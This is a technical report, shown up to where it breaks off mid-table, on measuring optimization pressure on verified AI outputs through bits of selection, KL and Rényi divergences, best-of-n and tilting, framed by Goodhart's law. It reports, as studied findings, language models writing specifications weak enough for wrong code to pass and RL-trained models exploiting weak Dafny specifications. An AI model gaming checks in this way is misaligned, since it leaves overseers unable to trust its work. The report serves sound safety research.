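# Measuring Optimization Pressure: Bits of Selection and Divergence from a Base Distribution

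## Choosing among outputs that a verifier has passed

Optimization pressure is how strongly a selection process favours high-scoring outputs, compared with an unselective source. Drawing a hundred plans from a language model and keeping the highest-scoring one applies a little pressure, and training the model on the same score for weeks applies much more. Researchers in AI safety want to measure this pressure because a score is nearly always an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and the gap between them can grow as selection gets stronger. Some measures record how improbable the chosen output was, and others record how far the whole distribution of outputs has moved. These measures give quite different guarantees about harm.

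The problem remains even when a checker has examined every candidate and thrown out the ones that break the rules.

### The verifier and the safe set

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs for controlling powerful AI systems. Each design has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the outside world, including what the modellers are unsure about. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier is an algorithm that guarantees, ideally with a proof that others can check, that the system or its output satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The verifier must approve each output before it can affect the world. In one example, the screening of DNA synthesis, the specification requires rejecting any sequence that could help to make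 a pathogen or a toxic chemical, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease.

In the formal version, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. For choosing among outputs, it is enough for the verifier to pass or reject each one. The outputs that pass form the safe set.

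Formal verification improves on testing. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) points out that when a program passes its tests, we learn only that no bug appeared on the inputs somebody tried. A proof covers every input, but only for the properties in the specification, and only as far as the world model is right.

The best evidence on incomplete specifications comes from software, where verifiers already exist. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in order. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives a less obvious example, a specification that a language model wrote for a Java method that swaps upper and lower case. For a lowercase letter, it requires only that the result be a capital letter, so "b" could become "Q". For any other input, it allows any result. The verifier raised no error. It also accepts an empty specification, which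 every program satisfies.

People sometimes write specifications that omit part of what they intended. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected thousands of formal specifications and inspected a random sample of the translated ones by hand. A handful admitted trivial solutions, in some cases because the human author had left out part of the accompanying description. The verifier cannot catch such an omission. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) observes that the usual pipeline checks a program against its specification but has little means of checking the specification against the intent. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), an experiment on 1,403 C programs, found that language models sometimes respond to incorrect code by writing a specification weak enough for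 the code to pass. Better prompting did not fully prevent this.

Plans that act on the world are harder to specify than sorting programs. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" is a vague word with disputed edge cases. As a starting point, they define an event as harmful, roughly, if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Someone still has to specify the default and the value of every outcome. It is therefore safer to assume that the safe set contains some harmful outputs, even if the verifier never makes an error.

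### Goodhart's law

A few harmful outputs in a large verified set may be tolerable if the user picks one at random, but hardly anyone does. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, so that optimization pressure on the specification stops once the system has met it. This is sensible, but it leaves open which of the accepted outputs to use. In practice, people choose by a score, such as money saved, speed, or a reward model's rating.

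The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997. Both are called Goodhart's law.

Suppose a hospital wants plans for cutting costs, and a verifier correctly passes 1,000 that comply with staffing law and fire rules. Ten of them would delay urgent scans, but the verifier has no rule about scans. The hospital ranks the plans by money saved. Delaying scans saves money, so these ten tend to rank high. If eight are in the top 100 and four are in the top ten, a randomly drawn plan has a 1% chance of being harmful when drawn from all 1,000, 8% from the top 100, and 40% from the top ten.

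These figures are hypothetical, and they depend on more harmful plans tending to score higher. If delaying scans had no effect on cost, the top ten plans would be no more harmful on average than the rest, and if delays raised costs, harder selection would make the chosen plan safer. Harm and score rising together is still a concern, because a plan that ignores something people care about usually has more ways to score well.

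*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the measure M as the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, so M = G + ξ. Selecting for high M therefore selects both for high G and for large errors in the output's favour, and which one dominates depends on how often extreme values of each occur. When G and ξ are both normally distributed, M and G stay correlated among the top outputs until selection becomes very severe. When G has a fixed maximum and ξ follows an exponential distribution, the average G rises and then levels off, so further selection is useless. When extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of G, M and G become negatively correlated among the top outputs, and selecting harder lowers G. The paper's rule of thumb for errors of that kind is that, with an overall correlation of 0.99 between M and G, keeping less than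 the top 14% can be counterproductive, and keeping the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

Goodhart's law does not always do harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the goal is independent of the measure's error. They describe a "benign" case in which the measure gradually stops being informative but the goal keeps rising, and they construct another in which the goal falls to its minimum.

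Harmful outputs can be selected from a safe set through what *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of agents, calls "extremal" Goodhart. The score and the goal agree over the ordinary range of outputs, but strong optimization leads outside that range, where they no longer agree. Typical outputs avoid this problem, which is the reason for measuring selection as a departure from the typical.

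In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained language models to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and based the reward on compiler and verifier outcomes. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. The verifier's verdicts were correct for the specifications it had, so training on them rewarded these unintended programs. After Tan removed the underspecified and vulnerable tasks, a new run that also let the models revise their attempts raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the runs differ in both tasks and method, comparing their final rates does not show how much of the first gain came from exploiting weak specifications.

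### Notation

Let x stand for one output, such as a plan. A probability distribution assigns each possible output a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1.

The base distribution, P, is the distribution over outputs from which one measures selection. It should be a source that people already regard as acceptably safe, such as the plans a competent person would write or a model's samples before anyone optimizes them. The selected distribution, Q, is the distribution of outputs after optimization or selection. In the hospital example, P gives each of the 1,000 plans a probability of 1/1,000. Drawing uniformly from the top ten produces a Q that gives each of those plans a probability of 1/10 and the other 990 a probability of 0.

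The process selects for a high score u(x). The harm c(x) is a nonnegative quantity that neither the score nor the specification captures. Usually nobody can compute c, and nobody needs to. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a forum post on a method of limited optimization, likewise assumes that the cost function is unknown except for a known upper bound on its average under the reference distribution.

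That average is an expectation. To get the expectation of c under P, multiply the harm of each output by its probability and add up the results:

E_P[c] = Σ P(x) · c(x)

The base-rate harm, h = E_P[c], is the expected harm of an output drawn from P, where c is the harm an output does. If one plan in 1,000 does 50 units of damage and the rest do none, h is 50/1,000, or 0.05. Often it is enough to let c be 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, and then h is the probability that an output drawn from P is harmful. Replacing P with Q gives E_Q[c], the expected harm after selection, which is what matters to anyone who uses the selected output.

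Taking the cost as unknown covers failures that no one foresaw. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent that maximizes its winnings on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. (The paper it announces, by Jessica Taylor, proposes the quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of P.)

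### Bits and nats

When selection happens in successive steps, the fractions kept multiply, so their logarithms add. The base-2 logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 2 to get it, so log₂ 8 = 3. Keeping 1 output in 10, and then 1 in 100 of those, keeps 1 in 1,000 overall. The base-2 logarithms of 10 and 100 are about 3.322 and 6.644, and they add up to about 9.966, the logarithm of 1,000.

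Amounts calculated with base-2 logarithms are in bits. One bit is a factor of two, such as keeping the better half. Mathematicians often prefer the natural logarithm, ln, which gives amounts in nats. One bit is about 0.693 nats, and one nat is about 1.443 bits. It is easy to get a guarantee wrong by confusing the two units, because an amount of 10 means a factor of 1,024 in bits and about 22,000 in nats.

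| Factor | Bits | Nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 6.91 |
| 10,000 | 13.29 | 9.21 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 13.82 |

The last row is the source of a common rule of thumb, found in the essay *Optimization*, that 20 bits are enough to hit a one-in-a-million target.

### One accepted plan in ten thousand

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the plans a generator writes is harmful. A verifier accepts 1 plan in 10 overall and rejects 99% of the harmful ones. The 1% of harmful plans it accepts are those whose harm the specification doesn't mention.

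Out of a million generated plans, 1,000 are harmful. The verifier accepts 100,000 plans in all, including 10 of the harmful ones, so 1 in 10,000 accepted plans is harmful. This rate is the probability that a plan is both harmful and accepted, divided by the probability that it is accepted: (0.001 × 0.01) / 0.1 = 0.0001.

The verifier has cut the fraction of unsafe plans, h, from 1/1,000 to 1/10,000. We take the accepted plans as the base distribution P, though we could instead start from the generator's raw output and count the verifier's filtering as part of the selection. Someone who wants a good plan then ranks the accepted plans by score and uses only those near the top.

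The result depends on how the harmful plans score. Suppose the scores of harmless accepted plans follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful ones follow the same curve shifted up by 2, because their shortcut raises their scores.

| Keep plans scoring above | Share of accepted plans kept | Harmful among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| no cut-off | all | 1 in 10,000 |
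| 0 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5,100 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 460 |
| 3 | 1 in 730 | 1 in 86 |
| 4 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 15 |

With no shift, every row would show 1 in 10,000. With a shift of 4, about 6 in 10 of the plans above the last cut-off would be harmful. Nobody knows the true shift, or whether the curves have this shape, because the harm is by definition the kind that the score and the specification miss. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit how far the 1 in 10,000 can rise when people choose the best accepted plans. It has to be based on h and some measure of how far Q has moved from P, not on a guess about how harm and score are related.

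## Bits of selection: how improbable a result is

The simplest way to measure selection is to take one result and calculate how unlikely it would have been to get a result at least that good without selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns this into a definition, which requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a way to measure how much of the outcome space a group of outcomes takes up. In a finite space, one can count the outcomes in the group.

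### Calculating the bits

Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one reached, including that outcome itself and any ties. Divide by the total number of outcomes. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one over this share. If some outcomes are more likely than others, use their probability under the base distribution P instead of a count:

bits(x) = −log₂ P(score ≥ u(x))

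The best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 3 bits, because only 1/8 of the outcomes are at least as good. The second best scores 2 bits, because 2/8 are at least as good, and the worst scores 0, because all of them are. A one-in-a-million result scores log₂(1,000,000), or about 19.9 bits.

Yudkowsky takes a logarithm because the share of possible outcomes at least as good as the result quickly becomes tiny. Someone who shuffled the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to match Shakespeare.

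The formula uses the probability of scoring at least as high as the result, so it still works when scores are continuous and each exact score has probability zero. If P spreads scores evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of scoring 0.999 or higher is 0.001, which is about 10 bits. Only a score of exactly 1 would have infinitely many bits.

A finite space limits the number of bits a result can score. The best of the hospital's 1,000 plans scores 9.97 bits, no matter how much time or computing power went into finding it. If five plans tie for first place, the limit is log₂(200), or 7.6 bits. A choice between two equally likely options scores at most 1 bit.

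### Changing the reference or the ranking

A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 forum post by the user mattmacdermott, describes a robot that tidies a room. If the owner believes the room would have been tidy without the robot with probability 1/2048, the result scores 11 bits. An owner with a tidy flatmate might put that probability at 1/4, in which case the same tidying scores 2 bits.

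Counting outcomes without weighting them by probability can inflate the number of bits. The second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because 2/8 of the outcomes are at least as good. Adding 1,016 worse outcomes that could never happen lowers that share to 2/1,024 and raises the score to 9 bits, though the process hasn't changed. If the base distribution gives the impossible outcomes zero probability, the score stays at 2 bits. This is a good reason to use a base distribution that describes what would really have happened without optimization.

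The number of bits depends on the ranking as much as on the reference. A hospital plan that ranks third out of 1,000 for money saved and 900th for patients' health would score 8.4 bits on the first ranking and 0.15 on the second. So bits of selection on a score don't directly measure harm.

Choosing the ranking after seeing the result can also inflate the score. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and then claims that the goal was exactly the sequence that came up, the result scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that attributing a goal to a process should shorten the description of what it does. Specifying the sequence as a goal takes 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses, so the supposed goal explains nothing.

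### Lucky results

In a lottery where players pick six numbers out of 49, one ticket in 13,983,816 wins the jackpot. If we rank outcomes by prize money, a jackpot scores 23.7 bits, even though no optimizer was involved.

Yudkowsky describes highly optimized events as strong evidence of an optimization process. They are, but strong evidence can still leave a hypothesis unlikely. Suppose an honest lottery ticket has about a 1 in 14 million chance of winning the jackpot, and one ticket in a billion belongs to a cheat who is certain to win. A win multiplies the odds of cheating by about 14 million, but the chance that the winner cheated is still only about 1.4%. If millions of people play, someone will probably win, so picking out the winner afterwards is itself a form of selection.

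A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raises a related objection and compares the measure to a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose we know that any optimizer at work would achieve at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance alone would produce a result at least that good only 1 time in 1,024. To infer that there is an optimizer, we need to know how likely the result would be both with and without one.

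Even an ordinary random draw scores more than zero. Take one output from P, and assume the scores are continuous, so that there are no ties. The draw is equally likely to land at any percentile, so the share of outputs at least as good is uniform between 0 and 1. The chance of a score of at least k bits is the chance of a share of at most 2^(−k), which is 2^(−k). The average of a nonnegative quantity is the area under the curve of these chances:

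average bits = ∫₀^∞ 2^(−k) dk = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44

A single random draw gets exactly 1 nat of selection on average, or about 1.443 bits. The median is 1 bit, since half of all draws land in the better half, and a few very lucky draws pull up the average. With a finite number of equally likely outcomes and no ties, the average is a little lower, at 1.09 bits for eight outcomes and 1.436 bits for 1,000.

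We should therefore expect a single result to have 1 or 2 bits even without selection. To conclude that a process selects, we would have to see it average more than 1.44 bits over many results.

### Objections and rival definitions

Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, asked what "a million random tries" means in an informal version of the definition, which describes a one-in-a-million solution as one that would take that many tries to match. Finding such a solution takes a million draws on average, but a million draws give only a 63% chance of finding one. A 50% chance takes about 693,000 draws, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6 million. Defining the bits by the share itself, here one in a million, removes this ambiguity but leaves open the harder part of his question, which is what distribution the tries should come from.

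Armstrong also objected that the bits measure how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. In his view, an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better is nothing to fear. A reader replied that the small improvement is a fact about the problem, since if half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, another 100 bits will add little.

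A few bits of selection can also make harm much more likely. Keeping only the hospital's top ten plans, which takes 6.6 bits, raised the chance of harm from 1% to 40%.

 

The number of bits doesn't depend on how difficult the search was or what resources it used. Another comment under Armstrong's post compares two tasks: finding the number that gives a required sum when added to another, and finding values that make a long logical formula true. The first is subtraction, while nobody knows a fast general method for the second. But if the tasks are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, solving either one scores the same number of bits. A program that tries every possibility also gets the maximum score if it has time to finish. A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggests calling the resources used "effort" and keeping "power" for the result. Leaving out effort is reasonable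 for bounding harm, because harm depends on which outputs the process ends up choosing.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares definitions that use different information. All of them use a default distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimizer. Yudkowsky's definition adds only a preference ordering, which is a ranking of the outcomes. The post also considers utility functions, which give each outcome a number and so show how much better one outcome is than another. Intuitively, reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst.

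One candidate measure takes each outcome's utility above that of the worst possible outcome and finds what fraction of the default average comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. The score is minus the logarithm of that fraction. This doesn't capture the intuition that motivated it, because the second best of three distinct outcomes always scores 0. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the average, so the top two account for all of it.

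The candidate score also depends on the worst outcome's utility, even if that outcome never happens. If four equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 10, reaching the best one scores −log₂(10/13), or 0.38 bits. Adding an outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero raises the score to −log₂(1,010/4,013), or 1.99 bits. The post rejects the definition because of this kind of sensitivity, but claims that an imaginary terrible outcome can make the score arbitrarily low. By the post's formula, the score instead approaches Yudkowsky's figure, which is 2 bits here, as the added outcome gets worse.

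John Wentworth's proposal, which the post also examines, gives each outcome a probability proportional to 2^u, where u is its utility. An efficient code uses shorter descriptions for more likely outcomes, so each extra unit of utility saves one bit of description. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing expected description length. But the units of utility are arbitrary, so doubling every utility doubles the number of bits saved without changing any preferences.

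Alex Altair, who has written his own formal account of optimization, replied in the comments that optimization doesn't need utilities, because it only means that a system moves up an ordering. An agent needs utilities when it has to choose between gambles, such as a certain second place and a coin toss between first and last. This defence works for describing how a system moves, but it is less helpful to someone choosing under uncertainty, for whom the sizes of the gains and losses matter.

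Other commenters worried that the measure depends on someone's beliefs. If you understand a machine completely, its success no longer surprises you, so it might seem to stop being an optimizer. But the probabilities describe the world without the machine, and learning exactly how the tidying robot works doesn't make the room any more likely to become tidy without it. Someone still has to decide what the world without the optimizer looks like, which is not obvious for a language model that has never existed in an unoptimized form.

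### How much control an observation can buy

A separate line of work, in physics and control theory, puts a limit on how far a process can narrow down outcomes. It uses entropy, the average uncertainty of a distribution:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy and a coin that always lands heads has 0. An open-loop controller acts without looking at the system, like a sprinkler on a timer. A closed-loop controller, also called a feedback controller, observes the system first. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

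ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

ΔH_closed is the entropy that the feedback controller removes, and ΔH_open is the most that any open-loop controller could remove. I(X;C) is the mutual information, or how much one can learn about the system's initial state from the controller's state. Each bit the controller observes therefore lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than an open-loop controller could.

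Their example is a system that is either 0 or 1, with a controller that can only leave it alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, flipping blindly leaves 1 bit of entropy. If the controller measures the state first and flips only the 1s, the system always ends at 0, so one bit of observation removes one bit of entropy. With a sensor that is right 90% of the time, the observation provides 0.53 bits of information. The system then ends at 0 with probability 0.9, and its entropy falls by 0.53 bits.

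In outline, the proof starts with observation, which reduces the average uncertainty from H(X) to H(X) − I(X;C). The controller then acts on this narrower distribution, and its action can remove at most ΔH_open more. Someone who doesn't know what the controller saw is at least as uncertain about the final state, so the total reduction can't exceed I(X;C) + ΔH_open.

ΔH_open has to be the maximum over every possible starting distribution, as Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, specifies. Otherwise the bound can fail. Suppose a system has 1,024 equally likely states, or 10 bits of entropy. One action sends the lower 512 states to state 0, another sends the upper 512 to state 0, and each leaves the other states alone. Either action removes 4.5 bits if chosen without observing the system. A controller that first observes which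 half the system is in can send it to state 0 every time, which removes all 10 bits, so one bit of observation has gained 5.5 bits. The inequality still holds with the maximum, because either action removes 9 bits when the system starts uniformly distributed over the half that the action moves, and 9 + 1 = 10.

The limit covers a single round of observing and acting. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the version for many rounds is very weak because it guarantees only that at least one strategy obeys the bound.

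Entropy reduction also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A controller that always forces the system into its worst state removes as much entropy as one that always reaches the best, whereas Yudkowsky's measure gives them opposite scores. The limit also doesn't cap selection in general, since a program that prints the same memorized plan every time removes all the entropy without observing anything.

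### One outcome or a whole process

Yudkowsky's measure applies to an outcome that has already happened. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* extends it to an action by averaging the bits over the outcomes the action might produce. The same averaging works for a selection process, and it gives simple results when the scores are continuous.

| Process | Average bits |
|---|---|
| Draw at random from the worst half of P | 0.44 |
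| Draw at random from all of P | 1.44 |
| Draw at random from the best half of P | 2.44 |
| Draw at random from the top 1 in 1,000 | 11.41 |

Drawing only from the top fraction s of P adds log₂(1/s) bits to the average of 1.44 bits for an unselected draw. Drawing only from the worst half subtracts 1 bit from that average, although it restricts P exactly as much as drawing only from the best half. Average bits therefore measure movement up the ranking, and a process can move far from P without gaining any.

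Luck is easy to mistake for selection when bits are added up over many results. A hundred independent random draws total about 144 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 14. A total of 150 bits is therefore unremarkable, but chance would be very unlikely to produce 250.

A process's average bits don't capture all of its properties. *Optimization* uses "power" only for optimization per unit of time, by analogy with physics, and lists robustness and retargetability as further measures of an optimizer's strength. A thermostat is robust if it keeps a room at its set temperature when someone opens a window, and retargetable because its owner can change the setting.

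Two processes can choose the same plan, with the same bits, and still differ in how likely they were to choose a harmful one. In the running example, 1 accepted plan in 10,000 is harmful. Suppose the harmful plans are the highest-scoring ones. One person draws an accepted plan at random and happens to get one at the boundary of the top 1 in 10,000 by score, which gives it 13.3 bits. This person's chance of drawing a harmful plan was 1 in 10,000. Another person always draws from the top 1 in 10,000 and gets the same plan, but was certain to draw a harmful one. A bound on expected harm therefore has to compare the probabilities that each process gives to every plan it might have chosen.

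## Divergence from a base distribution

The density ratio, Q(x)/P(x), is how many times as likely an output x is under the selected distribution Q as under the base distribution P. A ratio of 1 means that selection left the output's probability unchanged, and a ratio of 0 means that selection ruled the output out. The average ratio, weighted by probability under P, is always 1 because Q's probabilities add up to 1. Selection can therefore raise some ratios only by lowering others.

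A divergence combines all these ratios into one number, which is 0 when Q and P are identical. The common divergences differ in how much weight they give to the largest ratios.

### KL, Rényi, chi-squared and max-divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the density ratio, where the average is over outputs drawn from Q:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log(Q(x)/P(x))

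Suppose 90% of the plans from P save money on supplies and 10% save it on staff, while Q produces each kind half the time. If we treat each kind as a single outcome, the density ratios are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for supplies and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for staff. The KL divergence is 0.5 · log₂(0.56) + 0.5 · log₂(5) = 0.74 bits. Someone who knew both distributions and saw one plan from Q would get, on average, 0.74 bits of evidence that it came from Q rather than P.

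The Rényi divergence has a parameter α, called its order:

D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α − 1) · log Σ Q(x)^α · P(x)^(1−α)

Raising α gives more weight to the outputs with the largest ratios. The formula is undefined at α = 1, but its limit there is the KL divergence. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that the divergence never falls as α rises. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the max-divergence, the logarithm of the largest density ratio. In the example the largest ratio is 5, so the max-divergence is log₂(5) ≈ 2.32 bits.

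The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio under P. Here it is 0.9 · (0.56 − 1)² + 0.1 · (5 − 1)² = 1.78. It isn't in bits because it has no logarithm, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is log(1 + chi-squared), which is 1.47 bits here. The three values in bits for this pair of distributions are 0.74, 1.47 and 2.32.

### Which distribution comes first

KL divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the distributions in the example gives KL(P‖Q) = 0.53 bits instead of 0.74, and the difference can be far larger.

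Drawing from the hospital's top ten plans out of 1,000 gives KL(Q‖P) = log₂(100) ≈ 6.64 bits. The reverse divergence, KL(P‖Q), is infinite because P often produces the other 990 plans and Q never does. Under this measure, completely avoiding any group of plans would count as an infinite change, even if those plans were terrible.

Now suppose that Q draws from P 99% of the time and otherwise uses a plan that P never produces. KL(P‖Q) is only 0.014 bits, while KL(Q‖P) is infinite. We can't infer anything about a plan that P never produces from knowing that P is acceptably safe, so a measure meant to limit harm should be large when Q uses such a plan. The rest of the report therefore uses KL(Q‖P), which averages over the outputs that people will actually use.

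Papers use different notation. Van Erven and Harremoës define the divergence of P from Q, so their P plays the role of Q here. Mroueh (2024) calls KL(P‖Q) the "forward KL" in a table of divergences in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*.

### Ignoring part of an output

Suppose someone looks only at whether a plan delays urgent scans. The probability that it does is 1% under P and 40% under Q, the uniform choice from the top ten. The KL divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions is 1.70 bits, and the max-divergence is log₂(40) = 5.32 bits. Both are below the 6.64 bits for the full plans.

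Ignoring part of an output can't raise the divergence, because grouping outputs averages their density ratios. Of the ten plans that delay scans, four are in the top ten and have a ratio of 100, and the other six have a ratio of 0. The ratio for the group is the average, 40. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the divergence of order infinity can't rise, and a similar argument covers the other orders. Van Erven and Harremoës prove this result, called the data-processing inequality, for every order from 0 to infinity.

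The inequality also holds when the processing is random, as long as it treats outputs from P and Q in the same way. Carrying out a plan is one example, provided the consequences depend only on the plan and on chance, not on how someone chose the plan. Any limit on how far the distribution of plans under Q diverges from that under P then also applies to the distribution of consequences, even if nobody can predict those consequences.

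Divergence measured on a summary of the outputs, such as their length or topic, can be far too low, because selection may have changed something that the summary leaves out. If selection depends only on a score, however, plans with the same score have the same relative probabilities under Q as under P, so the divergence between the score distributions equals the divergence between the plan distributions.

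### Keeping the top fraction

Let Q be P restricted to its top-scoring fraction s. Each kept output has a density ratio of 1/s, and each discarded output has a ratio of 0. Every output that Q can produce has the same ratio, so it doesn't matter how much weight a divergence gives to the largest ones:

D_α(Q‖P) = log(1/s) for every α

Keeping the top 1 in 1,000 outputs gives 9.97 bits by the KL divergence, the max-divergence and the Rényi divergence of every order between them. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the Rényi divergence has the same finite value at every order only if the selected distribution Q is the base distribution P restricted to some set of outputs.

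Average bits of selection agree with divergence here too, since keeping the top fraction s raises both by log(1/s). But this agreement depends on keeping the top outputs. Restricting P to its worst 1 in 1,000 outputs also gives a divergence of 9.97 bits, because divergence doesn't depend on the ranking.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n outputs from P and keeps the highest-scoring one. It is a common way to improve a language model's answers without retraining it, and the number of draws is an obvious measure of pressure. Best-of-n does not keep a fixed fraction of P, so the measures no longer agree.

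Suppose the scores are continuous, so that no two outputs tie. Let t be the share of P that scores below an output. For a draw from P, t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a share below t only if all n draws do, which has probability tⁿ. Differentiating gives the density ratio:

Q(x)/P(x) = n · t^(n−1)

The ratio is largest at the top, where it equals n, so the max-divergence is log n. For the best of 1,000, it falls from 1,000 at the top to about 368 at the boundary of the top 0.1% and about 0.04 at the boundary of the top 1%.

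The KL divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) · ln t over outputs from Q. The average of ln t is −1/n, which gives

KL(Q‖P) = ln n − (n − 1)/n nats

Mroueh gives the other orders, again as exact values for continuous scores and upper bounds otherwise:

D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α − 1) · ln( n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) )

The chi-squared divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the base distribution is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The KL divergence of the base distribution from the best-of-n distribution is n − 1 − ln n. For 1,000 draws, this is 992 nats, compared with 5.9 nats in the opposite direction.

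The expected bits of selection take one more step. Mroueh's proof replaces the scores with random numbers from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which is also how the nats of selection of an unselected draw are distributed. Best-of-n keeps the largest of n such numbers. To find its average, imagine n alarm clocks, each set to ring after a random time from this distribution. The first rings after 1/n of an hour on average, the next after a further 1/(n − 1), and so on until the last, which takes one more hour. The expected selection is therefore the harmonic number

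H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats

| Draws | KL (bits) | Rényi, order 2 (bits) | Max-divergence (bits) | Expected bits of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 2.40 | 3.32 | 4.23 |
| 100 | 5.22 | 5.65 | 6.64 | 7.48 |
| 1,000 | 8.52 | 8.97 | 9.97 | 10.80 |

For 1,000 draws, the selection is 8.5 bits by KL divergence, 10.0 by max-divergence and 10.8 by expected bits of selection. KL is the lowest because it averages over all the outputs best-of-n might return, including those well below the top. The expected bits are the highest partly because even an unselected draw scores 1.44 bits on average, and subtracting that baseline leaves 9.36 bits.

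A limit of "9 bits" is therefore ambiguous. It allows 1,390 draws if it refers to KL divergence, 512 if it refers to max-divergence, and 286 if it refers to expected bits of selection.

### When outputs repeat

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL formula, which many papers had used as if it were exact, is only an upper bound in general. Its simplest counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of the better output under Q approaches 1, so the KL divergence approaches log 2, or 1 bit, from below. For 1,000 draws, the formula gives 8.5 bits.

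The formula fails because extra draws stop helping once they mostly repeat earlier outputs. If the best output has probability ε under P, the KL divergence levels off at log(1/ε) when n is much larger than 1/ε. Beirami and colleagues show that when no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. With 1,000 draws, the error is below 0.01 nats if no output has a probability above about 5 in a billion.

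Long answers from a language model easily meet this condition, but short ones may not. Beirami and colleagues tested the formula on Google's Gemma 9B language model and found it loose at around 20 draws for questions with predictable answers, such as the capital of France. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) train a model to imitate the best-of-n distribution in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, and they also note that the true KL divergence is smaller than the formula's value for a language model's discrete outputs.

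The largest ratio can also be lower than n. If someone draws 1,000 times with replacement from the hospital's 1,000 equally likely plans and keeps the best one drawn, there is a 37% chance of missing the best plan overall. That plan's probability rises from 1/1,000 to 0.632, a ratio of 632. The ratio can never exceed n, because an output's chance of appearing at least once in n draws is at most n times its probability in one draw.

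Using the formula for a process that really is best-of-n is therefore conservative, because it can overstate the divergence but not understate it.

### The highest score for a given KL divergence

Suppose we allow a KL divergence of at most some amount, and want the distribution with the highest average score within that limit. The answer is exponential tilting, which multiplies each output's probability by an exponential function of its score:

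Q_β(x) = P(x) · e^(β·u(x)) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β·u) under P, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β sets the strength of selection. It is 0 when there is no selection and rises as the limit on the KL divergence gets looser.

To see why tilting is best, substitute Q_β into the definition of KL divergence and rearrange. For any distribution Q,

E_Q[u] − KL(Q‖P)/β = (ln Z)/β − KL(Q‖Q_β)/β

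The first term on the right doesn't depend on Q. The second term, which is subtracted, is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q_β. So Q_β maximizes the left-hand side, and any distribution with a higher average score than Q_β must also have a higher KL divergence from P.

If scores under P follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, tilting shifts the curve up by β and produces a KL divergence of β²/2 nats. The average score is therefore the square root of twice the KL divergence in nats. The table compares three methods that all have a KL divergence of 8.52 bits.

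| Method | Average score | Largest density ratio |
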